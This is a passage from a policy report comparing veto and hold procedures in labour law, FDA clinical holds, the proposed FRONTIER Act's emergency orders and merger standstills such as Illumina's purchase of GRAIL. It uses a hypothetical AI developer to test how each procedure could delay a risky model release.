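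If the worker and management representatives disagree, either can ask an inspector to decide, but work can continue in the meantime. Management's representative can therefore prevent an immediate stoppage by not agreeing to it.

One certified member can act alone if the employer has adopted this procedure voluntarily, or if the Ontario Labour Relations Board has imposed it for a set period because the employer failed to protect its workers. The employer must then stop the work and investigate afterward. If it disagrees with the member, it can call an inspector. The board can also recommend placing an inspector at the workplace, at the employer's expense.

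Employers, workers and union representatives have 30 days to complain that a certified member used the power, or failed to use it, recklessly or in bad faith. The board can remove the member's certification, and its decision is final. A safety committee needs both grounds for complaint, since its members could harm the public by approving everything or the company by blocking everything.

The act also forbids employers to punish workers for following it. If a worker complains of retaliation, the employer has to prove that it did not retaliate. The act does not show how often certified members stop work or how readily management's representatives agree.

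### One launch under three laws

Suppose these procedures applied to Corvane's dispute over its March 2, 2027 launch. On February 19 the committee asks for a delay until the repairs are finished on March 30, and the executives refuse on February 24.

**Under the Dutch advice procedure**, Corvane has to wait until March 24. The committee appeals on March 22 and asks for a temporary order. If the court refuses, the model can go on sale on March 24, six days before the repairs are ready. If the court grants the order, the launch could stay on hold until the final ruling, which in an average case would come around August 19, long after the repairs. The two sides would probably settle before then.

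**Under the Dutch consent procedure**, Corvane cannot lawfully launch until the committee agrees or a judge gives permission. It might argue that the contracts it has signed for early March are an important economic reason.

**Under the German procedure**, Corvane cannot launch on March 2 either. Suppose it asks for a conciliation board on February 25, the two sides agree on a chair by March 3, and the board meets on March 11. The members split three to three. After more discussion, the chair votes with the committee's side for a launch on March 30, provided the safeguards pass a new test. Corvane then has until March 25 to challenge the decision. If the chair had voted with management, the model could have gone on sale on March 12. A dispute over who chairs the board could delay the process by weeks.

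Under the Ontario procedure, the committee's certified member asks a supervisor to investigate on February 19 and calls in management's certified member on February 22. If the two members agree, they can stop the launch that day and lift the stop order when the repairs are finished. If they disagree, the committee's member needs a decision from an inspector before March 2.

Corvane would also have to be breaking a rule. A drafter could make a breach of the developer's own safety framework count as breaking a rule, but the breach would be hard to prove if the framework were vague.

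| Procedure | Can Corvane launch on March 2? | What happens if nobody takes the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch advice | No | Launch on March 24 |
| Dutch consent | No | No lawful launch |
| German conciliation | No | No lawful launch |
| Ontario, members disagree | Yes | Launch on March 2 |
| Ontario, both members order a stop | No | The stop continues |
| Ontario, one member may act alone and orders a stop | No | The stop continues |

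### Why the default matters

The side that gets its way if nobody acts has the stronger bargaining position. Under the Dutch advice procedure, that side is management, which can wait out the month while the council has to find a lawyer, file a case and persuade a court to intervene quickly. Management has to reach an agreement or go to the board under the German procedure, so it has a reason to negotiate before it announces a date.

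The figures are consistent with this but do not prove it. Dutch councils rarely go to court and now rarely win when they do, though many may gain something by threatening to go. The German figures are for companies rather than cases and cover different subjects, so comparing them with the Dutch figures does not show which law gives a council more influence.

If releases are blocked by default, a safety committee could also stall them by asking for one more test after another. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung warned works councils about employers stalling in the same way. A committee with a binding veto therefore needs a deadlock procedure with a deadline, which research ethics boards lack.

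A law could borrow from all three systems. German employers and works councils can set up a standing conciliation board before any dispute arises, and a law could also require an AI developer to agree in advance on a panel with a technically qualified chair. The developer would hold the release for up to ten working days while the panel considered the dispute. As in Germany, neither side could block a decision by staying away. A committee member who delayed a release in bad faith could lose the power to do so, as in Ontario.

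The law would still have to specify what happens if the panel misses its deadline. It could let the company sell access through an interface but bar it from releasing the weights until the panel decides. If even limited access seemed too dangerous, a government agency with the power to impose its own hold could do so.

### Employees have a vote, but outsiders do not

Works councils and workplace safety committees mainly protect people inside the company. Employees elect the council, know the workplace and can remove representatives who serve them badly. A safety committee for AI releases would mainly protect people outside the company who have never heard of it and cannot vote for its members. Rules designed for employees may therefore not work for outsiders.

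The texts support part of this objection. A German conciliation board must consider the interests of the business and the employees concerned, and the act does not mention the public. Ontario's stoppage power applies only when a worker is in danger. Under SER guidance in the Netherlands, effects such as changes to jobs, working conditions and lines of authority determine whether a company needs its council's advice on an AI tool. A model that endangered the public but did not affect the developer's own staff might never meet that test.

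Dutch law is somewhat broader in other respects. Companies must seek the council's advice on important environmental measures, and the council must promote care for the environment. The Supreme Court's 2018 ruling also requires employers to consider all the legitimate interests connected with the business that they can know about. Employee representatives can therefore raise concerns beyond pay and working conditions. But the people who elect them may not want them to, because employees of an AI developer may own shares in it and prefer an early launch.

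The difference matters most when the two sides settle. If a works council drops its case in return for better redundancy terms, the employees it represents benefit, but if a safety committee drops its objection in return for a larger budget, the public still bears the risk. The high rate of withdrawn cases in the Netherlands is therefore less reassuring for AI than for employment disputes.

A law could require the committee to send any settlement to a regulator, together with its original objection and the test results. The regulator could continue the case if the committee had given up too easily. Outsiders would still have no vote, but the regulator would have the right to act for them.

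Committee members would also need expert help to judge a danger that they do not face themselves. According to the Federal Ministry of Justice text, German law treats outside expertise as necessary when a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, so the council does not first have to prove that it needs an expert. A law could give a safety committee the same right.

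## Time-limited holds: drug trials and the emergency orders proposed for AI

An override notice can stop a release only if the agency that receives it can delay releases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, has long been able to place temporary holds on drug trials, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department place them on AI models.

### How the FDA stops a drug trial

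Before testing a new drug on people, a company sends the FDA an application with its animal test results, a description of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. Under FDA regulations, the company does not need a letter of approval and may begin the trial 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency orders a clinical hold.

For a first trial in people, the FDA can order a hold if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the doctors running the trial are not qualified, or if the company has given those doctors misleading or incomplete information. It can also order one if the application does not contain enough information to assess the risks, in which case reviewers don't have to show that the drug is dangerous. For later and larger trials, the FDA can also order a hold if the design clearly cannot answer the question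 the trial is meant to answer.

A full hold stops all the work under an application, and a partial hold stops only some of it. In April 2018, the FDA placed a partial hold on the cancer drug tazemetostat after a patient taking it developed a second cancer. Its maker, Epizyme, could not enroll new patients, but patients already benefiting from the drug could keep taking it. The FDA lifted the hold that September and approved the drug in 2020.

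Unless patients are in immediate danger, the FDA must try to settle the problem with the company before ordering a hold. It can give the order by telephone, but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. The company then answers each point. Within 30 days of receiving a complete response, the agency must lift the hold or explain why it is keeping it. The company can also appeal to more senior officials.

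If the FDA doesn't respond before a hold is imposed, the trial can begin. Once a hold is in place, the trial stays closed until the FDA allows it to proceed, even if the agency misses its deadline to reply. The time limits therefore apply to the agency's replies, and the hold can last indefinitely.

A company that continues a drug trial during a hold breaks federal law, because it generally may not ship an unapproved drug for testing without an application in effect. AI developers face no such default ban, so an agency that wanted to stop a model's release would need a law making it illegal to release a model during a hold.

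### How often holds happen

*Investigational New Drug applications* (Lapteva and Pariser, 2016) covers roughly 1,400 applications that the FDA's drug center received in one year. The agency placed about 9% of them on hold. Common problems included gaps in the toxicity evidence, the information about the drug's quality and the trial plan. Many holds therefore concerned missing or inadequate evidence, a problem that a company can often fix by supplying more.

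The 9% figure understates the FDA's influence because companies often change a trial during the first 30 days to avoid a hold, and the figure doesn't count those changes. It also doesn't measure how long a hold lasts, which depends heavily on how quickly the company can answer. In 2018 the FDA held up the first American trial of Vertex and CRISPR Therapeutics' gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease for a little over four months. The FDA approved the treatment in December 2023.

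Holds survive commercial pressure fairly well because the cost of delay is not among the grounds the FDA considers. A company can argue that its trial is safe, but having promised investors results by the summer does not help its case. The comparison with AI is limited because a clinical hold protects a fairly small number of people in an experiment, and the company still needs FDA approval before it can sell the drug. A hold on an AI model might be the only check before millions of people can use it.

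### What a deadline does to the reviewers

A time limit protects the company from endless delay, but it may also make reviewers careless. The best evidence comes from a different stage of the FDA's work, the decision to let a drug onto the market. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees toward the cost of reviews, and in return the FDA has committed to deadlines. A drug is not approved automatically if the FDA misses its deadline, but the agency has to answer to Congress and the industry for its record, and the fee program needs renewing every five years.

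In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that once the FDA's review deadlines took effect, approvals bunched up in the weeks just before them. They then compared what happened after drugs went on sale, between those the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline and those it had approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
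|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs have such problems, so the study is better evidence that a difference exists than of how large it is.

FDA staff wrote in the same journal that the dataset contained errors, including in which drugs it counted as approved just before a deadline, and that the relationship did not hold up in their own analysis. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the data, reran the analysis and reported that their main conclusion stood. A 2012 study by Carpenter and three other researchers in the *American Journal of Political Science* again found that approvals clustered before deadlines, and that these drugs had more withdrawals, severe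 warnings and safety alerts. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines may have cut short the last stage of discussion.

Another explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them reach the deadline. If that fully explained the effect, drugs approved after a missed deadline should cause at least as much trouble, and those drugs were in the comparison group. That makes haste more plausible as a cause, but a study of this kind can't rule out other differences between the drugs. The effect is still worrying for anyone designing a hold, because these reviewers could keep a drug off the market even after missing their deadline. Reviewers who lose that power at the deadline would have more reason to hurry, or to accept whatever the company offers on the last day.

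### A hold without a procedure

The US government has already shut down a commercial AI model once. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Schiff's office, says the department relied on a rarely used authority and cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from the public entirely.

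Anthropic restored global access on July 1, nineteen days after the order. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concluded that the country had no clear, public process for restricting a privately developed model. Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, took no position on whether the order was justified. He objected that officials had relied on export controls, which were not designed for AI models, and had given the company no due process.

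The order shows that a government hold can take a leading model off the market almost at once. But outsiders could not tell what evidence would have justified the hold, or what Anthropic had to do to end it. The threat of another order also affects releases that the government does not formally stop. On June 2, the White House had created a voluntary pre-release review of advanced models, which HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes as backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

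### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would replace this kind of improvisation with a fixed procedure. Under the July U.S. House text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", roughly a present or impending danger of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The order could cover development and internal use as well as deployment, so the Secretary could act before a model is released.

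An order could be narrow, like a partial clinical hold. It could bar certain users or uses, or apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model, such as one fine-tuned and renamed by the company, and later models trained largely on its outputs.

The process has two stages. First, the Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence, before completing a technical assessment. The company must get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent. The company then has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, holds the hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The department must give the company all the information it relied on and has the burden of showing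 that "adequate evidence supports the order".

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If the company requests a hearing, the order lapses seven days after the decision or at the 45-day limit, whichever comes first. The Secretary can issue a second provisional order only if the facts are materially different.

To continue the hold, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force, with a full written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, so a hold could last for years, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point. The FDA has no duty to justify a clinical hold again at set intervals, since the hold continues until the agency lifts it.

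Every order must state what would end it. The company can apply to have it lifted at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must send each order to four congressional committees within three days. Final orders are published with redactions, but provisional orders are not, so the public might not learn why a model was unavailable for six weeks.

### The outside evaluator's 72 hours

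The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside evaluator to assess how well they manage catastrophic risk. If the evaluator determined that a model's protections were inadequate in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at most. An evaluator that failed to refer such a case could lose its license, though the bill would largely shield it from lawsuits.

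Unlike an auditor under section 10A, the evaluator would report directly to the government and would not need to find that a law had been broken. The bill strengthens the June draft it developed from. Bullock had criticized that draft because developers might not have to do anything meaningful about an evaluator's recommendations.

The main weakness is that the bill has the evaluator refer the matter for "consideration" but sets no deadline for the Secretary to reply and does not require a written decision. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who runs the program, but the Under Secretary cannot issue an order alone. If the Secretary does not take the danger seriously, the referral may not result in an order. This is a realistic possibility, since Bullock wrote in July that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety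 concerns. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the referrals, so at least someone outside the department might know that a warning had been ignored.

The 72 hours also start only when the evaluator reaches its conclusion. The bill requires a full assessment report at least every six months, and a supplemental report within seven days if new information shows that an earlier conclusion no longer holds. It does not require the evaluator to assess each model before release, so a developer could launch a model between reports, and the evaluator might reach its conclusion after the public had it.

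If the evaluator finds serious weaknesses but no imminent danger, the developer only has to send the department its plans for fixing them, along with the evaluator's opinion. The developer can take up to 21 days after a supplemental report to do this, and the procedure doesn't prevent a launch in the meantime.

### Corvane's launch under section 8

Suppose Corvane is large enough to need an evaluator, and the evaluator agrees with the safety committee about the flaw in the biological safeguards. Corvane still wants to launch on March 2, 2027, and its engineers still need until March 30.

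| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 22 | The evaluator concludes that the launch would pose an imminent catastrophic risk. |
| February 25 | Its 72 hours end, and it refers the matter to the Secretary. |
| March 1 | After hearing briefly from Corvane, the Secretary issues a provisional order that forbids the launch until the safeguards pass a new test. |
| March 5 | Corvane asks for a hearing. |
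| March 30 | The engineers finish the repairs, the safeguards pass the test, and Corvane applies to have the order lifted. |
| April 4 | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing. |
| April 13 | Last day for the Secretary to answer Corvane's application. |

If the Secretary upheld the provisional order on April 4 but issued no final order, the hold would end on April 11. A final order issued on April 4 could last until July 3. But because the safeguards had passed the test by then, the Secretary would have to lift the hold rather than extend it.

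The procedure would give the engineers the four weeks the committee had asked for, and would probably add as much as two weeks of paperwork. The hard part is the first step, because the Secretary would have to find that a catastrophe was impending when the people with the best information might still disagree about it. Corvane could argue that a flaw in a safeguard is not an imminent catastrophe, because someone would still have to find the flaw, build a weapon and use it. In a similar position, the FDA could order a hold just because it lacked the information to assess the risk.

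### Six weeks without a judge

Corvane could not challenge the provisional order in court for weak evidence, because no court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on a claim that the law or the Secretary's position is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse on day 45, it seems no judge would ever consider whether the evidence had supported it. A Secretary who wanted to harm a company could use this gap to ruin one launch, though not the same launch twice on the same facts.

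The US District Court for the District of Columbia would hear all challenges to final orders. It would have to set a schedule within ten days, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. The court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, a court normally asks whether officials considered the evidence and explained their decision sensibly, not whether it would have made the same decision.

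A company that released the model anyway would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as another violation, so 45 days of defiance could cost $450 million. That may not deter a developer that expects to earn more from the launch, but the other penalties probably would. Anyone who willfully broke an order or directed others to do so could go to prison for up to ten years. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, which the judge would have to grant on proof that the company had violated the order or was about to. Under section 8, the government would not have to show that waiting would cause irreparable harm, as it normally might.

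Section 8 would also restrain the government. Federal officials, including the President, could limit a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk only by using section 8, and a developer could sue if they tried another route. This might not prevent a repeat of the June order, because officials could describe their concern as espionage or unfair access by a foreign power and argue that section 8 does not apply.

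### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* the same month as the order against it. The framework supports some authority to block or deter dangerous models, but offers lawmakers several designs. Under one, the agency could act only by suing the developer. For imminent risks, the framework suggests fast lawsuits or provisional measures that would end after a set period unless a court upheld them.

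The framework also lists violations that could justify action, including failing to publish a required risk report, hiring an evaluator with a conflict of interest, and giving the evaluator too little time or access for a thorough assessment. Such failures are far easier to prove than an impending catastrophe. As with the FDA's rule on insufficient information, a developer could not benefit from uncertainty it created by withholding test results. Remedies range from fines to a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation.

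A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, would limit emergency orders much more tightly. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case before it could block a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve losses of more than $1 billion or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, as under the FRONTIER Act, but would not need a license.

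One court in Washington could suspend the model for an initial 45 days, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. Both bills therefore allow a first hold of about the same length. While the government and the company disagree about the evidence, the model stays closed under the FRONTIER Act but can go on sale under the draft.

The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would cause to the developer, its users and the public. The launch date would then become relevant, because Corvane's lawyers could present its signed contracts as evidence of harm. Those contracts would have no clear place in a finding under section 8. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed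 out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

Time would be a bigger problem. If the evaluator's warning reached the department on Thursday, February 25, officials would have until Monday evening to understand the test results, write a detailed petition and persuade a judge who might never have handled an AI case. Otherwise the model would go on sale on Tuesday. A ruling a week later would be useless if Corvane were publishing the weights.

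*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that the draft turned the ideas in the June framework into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. Anthropic called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough", and Cimino promised to revise it. Hashim saw the draft as the work of a company that wanted to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it.

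That worry is reasonable, because Anthropic had lost its main product for nineteen days for reasons the government did not disclose, and section 8 would still allow a six-week hold without a judge. But the June framework had suggested a better answer. A provisional order could take effect immediately and lapse after, say, 14 days unless a court upheld it. The government could then stop a dangerous launch in time, and an official acting in bad faith could delay the company by two weeks at most.

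| | FDA clinical hold | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | October draft from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders it | The FDA | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| What justifies it | Unreasonable risk, or too little information to assess the risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk of mass harm from listed causes |
| First period | No limit | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
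| During a dispute | Trial stays closed | Model stays closed | Model stays available until the court acts |

### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee session on the bill and for new language on containing models, Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. As of September 17, none of the eleven AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

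In the Senate, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, were working on a separate bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 and might appear within a week. Its text was not public at the time. Cruz described it as covering catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which leaves unclear whether it would allow a hold. Newsquawk (2026) later relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had stalled the senators' agreement.

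Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The details of section 8 may therefore change, but lawmakers will still have to choose between letting an agency act first and requiring a court order.

### If a company's committee started the clock

A safety committee could act earlier than the Secretary. Corvane's committee had the test results on February 15, ten days before the evaluator's referral reached the government. It also knows the engineers, so it can judge whether a repair really needs four weeks. If the law let the committee impose a short hold, the agency would not have to understand a new model over a weekend.

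The grounds for a hold could be wider too. Imminent catastrophe is a sensible test for an order that carries prison sentences and can last for months. For a first hold of 30 days, a law could use the FDA's test, which would let the committee act whenever it lacks the information to assess a serious risk. Management would then have a reason to deliver test results early, because late results would delay the launch.

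But executives have more influence over a committee than over an agency, and could keep asking the committee to lift its hold. If the committee had to publish or file its reasons for lifting a hold early, a sudden change of mind would be easier to notice.

The drug deadlines suggest that a committee with 30 days to decide will probably make many of its decisions just before the deadline, cutting discussion short. The law could reduce this pressure by starting the 30 days only when management has answered all of the committee's questions, as the FDA does with its own deadline to reply. To prevent endless questions, the committee would have to list them all at the start and could add more only if new facts emerged.

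To keep management from waiting out the 30 days, the committee should have to send its reasons and the test results to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of starting a hold, the same limit that evaluators would face. The Secretary would then have almost four weeks to decide whether to issue a provisional order, and would have to answer in writing before the hold expired. If the answer was no, Corvane could launch. If the Secretary did not answer, the hold could continue for one more fixed period, so that Corvane could not launch just because the agency had failed to respond.

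The committee's hold would also need penalties. Section 8 punishes only violations of a government order, so a chief executive who ignored the committee would face no penalty under it. Congress could apply the same daily fine to any release during a committee hold and reserve the criminal penalties for defying the Secretary. The penalties for breaking a committee hold would be lighter because a committee acts on less evidence and gives the company fewer procedural protections.

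A state might try to create such a committee without waiting for Congress. The FRONTIER Act would override new state rules for developers on disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting, but it would not clearly override rules creating a review body inside the company. The October draft would leave states less room, because it was also meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

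## Waiting periods for every company: merger control and Illumina's early closing

The 30 days that must pass before a first drug trial are a standstill, a waiting period that the law imposes on every company, whatever the risk. Since the 1970s, American law has also required companies planning a large merger to notify the government and wait before closing the deal. The European Union has a similar rule, and in August 2021 the biotechnology company Illumina knowingly closed a deal despite it. The case is a useful guide to what might happen if an AI developer released a model after its safety committee had forbidden it.

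### File, then wait

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) enforce merger law. Until Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act in 1976, companies often completed mergers before the agencies had time to study them. Even when the agencies could show that a completed merger was illegal, legal principles often prevented courts from undoing it, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The act lets the agencies review a merger while they can still stop it.

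In most cases the buyer and the seller must both file descriptions of the deal and their businesses. They then wait 30 days, or 15 if the deal is a bankruptcy sale or a cash tender offer, in which the buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares. The agencies can end the wait early if they see no problem. If the agency handling the case needs more information, it issues a "second request". The companies then cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied and, in most cases, waited another 30 days. If the agency still has not acted, they may close.

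The default therefore favors the companies, but only after they have answered the questions, so a company that is slow to produce documents waits longer.

In fiscal year 2025, companies reported 2,006 deals. The agencies could have issued a second request for 1,944 of them.

| Stage | Deals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for a second request | 1,944 | 100% |
| One agency cleared to investigate | 189 | 9.7% |
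| Second request issued | 41 | 2.1% |

The agencies took enforcement action against 18 deals that year, including two that the companies either did not have to report or did not report. Some led to lawsuits or settlements, and in others the companies abandoned or restructured the deal after officials raised concerns. About 98% of eligible deals received no second request, and that share has stayed between 97% and 98.4% for ten years, even when filings jumped to 3,520 in 2021.

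A standstill can sort cases this way because it starts without anyone having to make an accusation. A safety committee that orders a hold has to confront its own executives, and may hesitate. Under a standstill, the release is already on hold, and the committee only has to say whether it needs more time. The wait may also ease the pressure to launch before a rival, since the rival has to wait too.

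Waiting periods delay harmless mergers, and early clearance is supposed to reduce that delay. In 2016 the agencies granted 1,102 of 1,374 requests to end the wait early. From 2022 to 2024 they granted only eight of 2,983. Early clearance returned in February 2025, according to the American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back*, and the agencies granted 265 of 911 requests that fiscal year. An AI law could avoid such swings by making early release a right once the safety committee and an outside evaluator have both stated in writing that they do not object.

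### The price of closing early

A company that breaks the American filing or waiting rules owes up to $53,088 for each day of the violation. It can break the waiting rule without formally closing the deal. In January 2025 three oil producers agreed to pay $5.6 million because the buyers had taken over much of the target's daily business during the wait. This was a record penalty for "gun-jumping", or taking control too soon, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses Record Gun Jumping Penalty Secured by FTC* (2025), and it still appears to be the largest American one.

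Two settlements in the summer of 2026 were larger, but they mainly concerned missing or misleading filings. In July the medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences and the seller of a company it had bought agreed to pay $12 million. The FTC alleged that they had set the price at $115 million plus later payments, just under the $119.5 million reporting threshold, while Edwards separately invested $25 million in the seller. Edwards tried to buy the target's only competitor a day later. Both companies denied wrongdoing. An AI developer could similarly avoid review by splitting a release into several "tests", each too small to trigger one.

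In August the private equity firm KKR agreed to pay $250 million, more than twenty times any earlier penalty under the act. The government accused it of altering documents in filings for eight deals, omitting required documents for ten and failing to file for two, according to Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026). KKR disputes this account. The penalty came at least three and a half years after the deals, which dated from 2021 and 2022.

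Neither company paid the maximum penalty. The FTC and DOJ put KKR's maximum at more than $650 million, and KKR paid less than two-fifths of that. Edwards and the seller paid less than a third of their maximum, which was more than $38 million according to Davis Polk's *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR*. A company deciding whether to break a rule will probably consider the likely settlement, which can be much smaller than the statutory maximum.

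### Illumina buys GRAIL

Illumina makes machines that read DNA. In 2016 it founded GRAIL, which develops a blood test for about 50 types of cancer, and spun it off later that year. In September 2020 Illumina announced that it would buy GRAIL back for $8 billion.

GRAIL had no revenue in Europe, so the deal fell below the thresholds for European review. But other companies developing cancer tests depended on Illumina's machines, and owning GRAIL would have given Illumina a reason to disadvantage them. In April 2021 the European Commission, which reviews large mergers for the EU, accepted a request from France and five other countries to examine the deal, and the standstill then applied. Nine days later Illumina went to court, arguing that the Commission had no jurisdiction.

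The FTC was also trying to block the deal. In May it dropped its request for an injunction because it believed the European standstill already prevented Illumina from closing, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Telephonic Rulings of the Court* (2024), a decision in a later shareholder case. That left the standstill as the main barrier to closing.

Illumina closed the deal on August 18, 2021, four weeks into the Commission's in-depth investigation. Its lawyer later told the Delaware court, "It was a knowing closing." Illumina promised to hold GRAIL as a separate company during the review, and almost immediately set aside about $450 million for a possible fine.

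The Commission concluded that Illumina had "strategically weighed up the risk of a gun-jumping fine" against the risk of a high break-up fee if the purchase failed. It found that Illumina had also considered the profits it might make by closing early, even if it later had to sell GRAIL. *EU Illumina-Grail Fine Cools Cos.' Merger Control Approach* (Cisnal de Ugarte and Fleischer, 2023) puts the break-up fee at $300 million. On these figures, a fine would cost Illumina about $150 million more than walking away, or about 2% of GRAIL's price. That difference was small enough to tempt a company that expected GRAIL to be very profitable.

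The Commission responded on October 29, 72 days after the closing, with interim measures listed in the European Commission's *Mergers* (2021). An independent manager would run GRAIL in GRAIL's own interest, and the two companies could not share confidential business information beyond their normal dealings. Illumina had to keep funding GRAIL, and GRAIL had to prepare for a possible separation. Disobeying could bring a further fine, or payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Wolters Kluwer's *EC Imposes Unprecedented Fines on Illumina and Grail for Gun Jumping* notes that Illumina obeyed, making it possible to separate the companies later.

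The Commission prohibited the merger in September 2022. In July 2023 it fined Illumina €432 million, the legal maximum of 10% of the company's annual revenue. The largest earlier fine for gun-jumping, against the telecommunications company Altice, had been about 1% of revenue. The Commission also fined GRAIL a symbolic €1,000 for its role. *European Commission Levies Record Fines on Illumina, GRAIL Merger* (Proffitt, 2023) reported that Illumina called its fine "unlawful, inappropriate and disproportionate" and said it would appeal.

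The FTC ordered Illumina to divest GRAIL in spring 2023, and the European Commission did the same in October. In December a US appeals court found that substantial evidence supported the FTC's conclusions, but sent the case back because the FTC had used the wrong legal standard. Two days later Illumina announced that it would divest GRAIL. It completed the spin-off on June 24, 2024, nearly three years after closing the purchase, and kept 14.5% of the shares.

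Ten weeks later, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had never had jurisdiction, because it could not accept a referral from countries whose own merger laws did not let them review the deal. Three days later, the Commission withdrew its decisions on the merger, including the fine (European Commission, *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188*, 2024).

Illumina had been right about the law and no longer owed the fine, but it had given up GRAIL. By then it had written off $4.7 billion related to GRAIL, about ten times the fine. Some of that loss might have occurred even without the regulators, because a company writes down an asset when it seems to be worth less than the company paid for it.

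### Obey first, argue later

An executive who wanted to ignore a safety committee would probably argue, as Illumina did, that the rule did not apply, rather than admit to breaking the law. The company might say that the launch was a test, that the committee had missed a deadline or that a member had a conflict of interest. If a good argument were enough to justify going ahead, companies with inventive lawyers could avoid the veto.

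The Delaware court dealt with this problem in July 2024, before the EU's highest court had ruled. An Illumina shareholder wanted to see the legal advice behind the board's decision to close. Illumina replied that the decision was a matter of business judgment and that its directors had believed the standstill was illegal. The judge found some evidence that the board had knowingly violated a law in force, so closing the deal might be misconduct even if the Commission turned out to lack jurisdiction. He quoted an earlier case, "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," and said that directors who dislike a law can lobby to change it but cannot be loyal to the company while knowingly breaking the law for profit.

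The shareholder needed only a credible basis for suspicion, the lowest standard of proof in Delaware law, and the judge did not decide whether the directors had done wrong. Still, the reasoning would matter to developers incorporated in Delaware, such as OpenAI. If a statute made a committee's veto binding, directors who voted to release a vetoed model could face claims from their own shareholders.

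The judge compared the standstill to a court order that preserves the status quo while a court decides whether it has jurisdiction. In Delaware, a court can punish someone for disobeying such an order even if it later finds it had no jurisdiction. An AI statute could adopt the same rule and require a company to obey a veto until a court or regulator sets it aside.

That would be unfair if setting it aside took as long as it did for Illumina, which waited more than three years for a final answer on jurisdiction. A developer's model could be obsolete well before then. The law should therefore give the company a hearing on whether the committee had authority to act, with a decision within days.

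### What a court could undo

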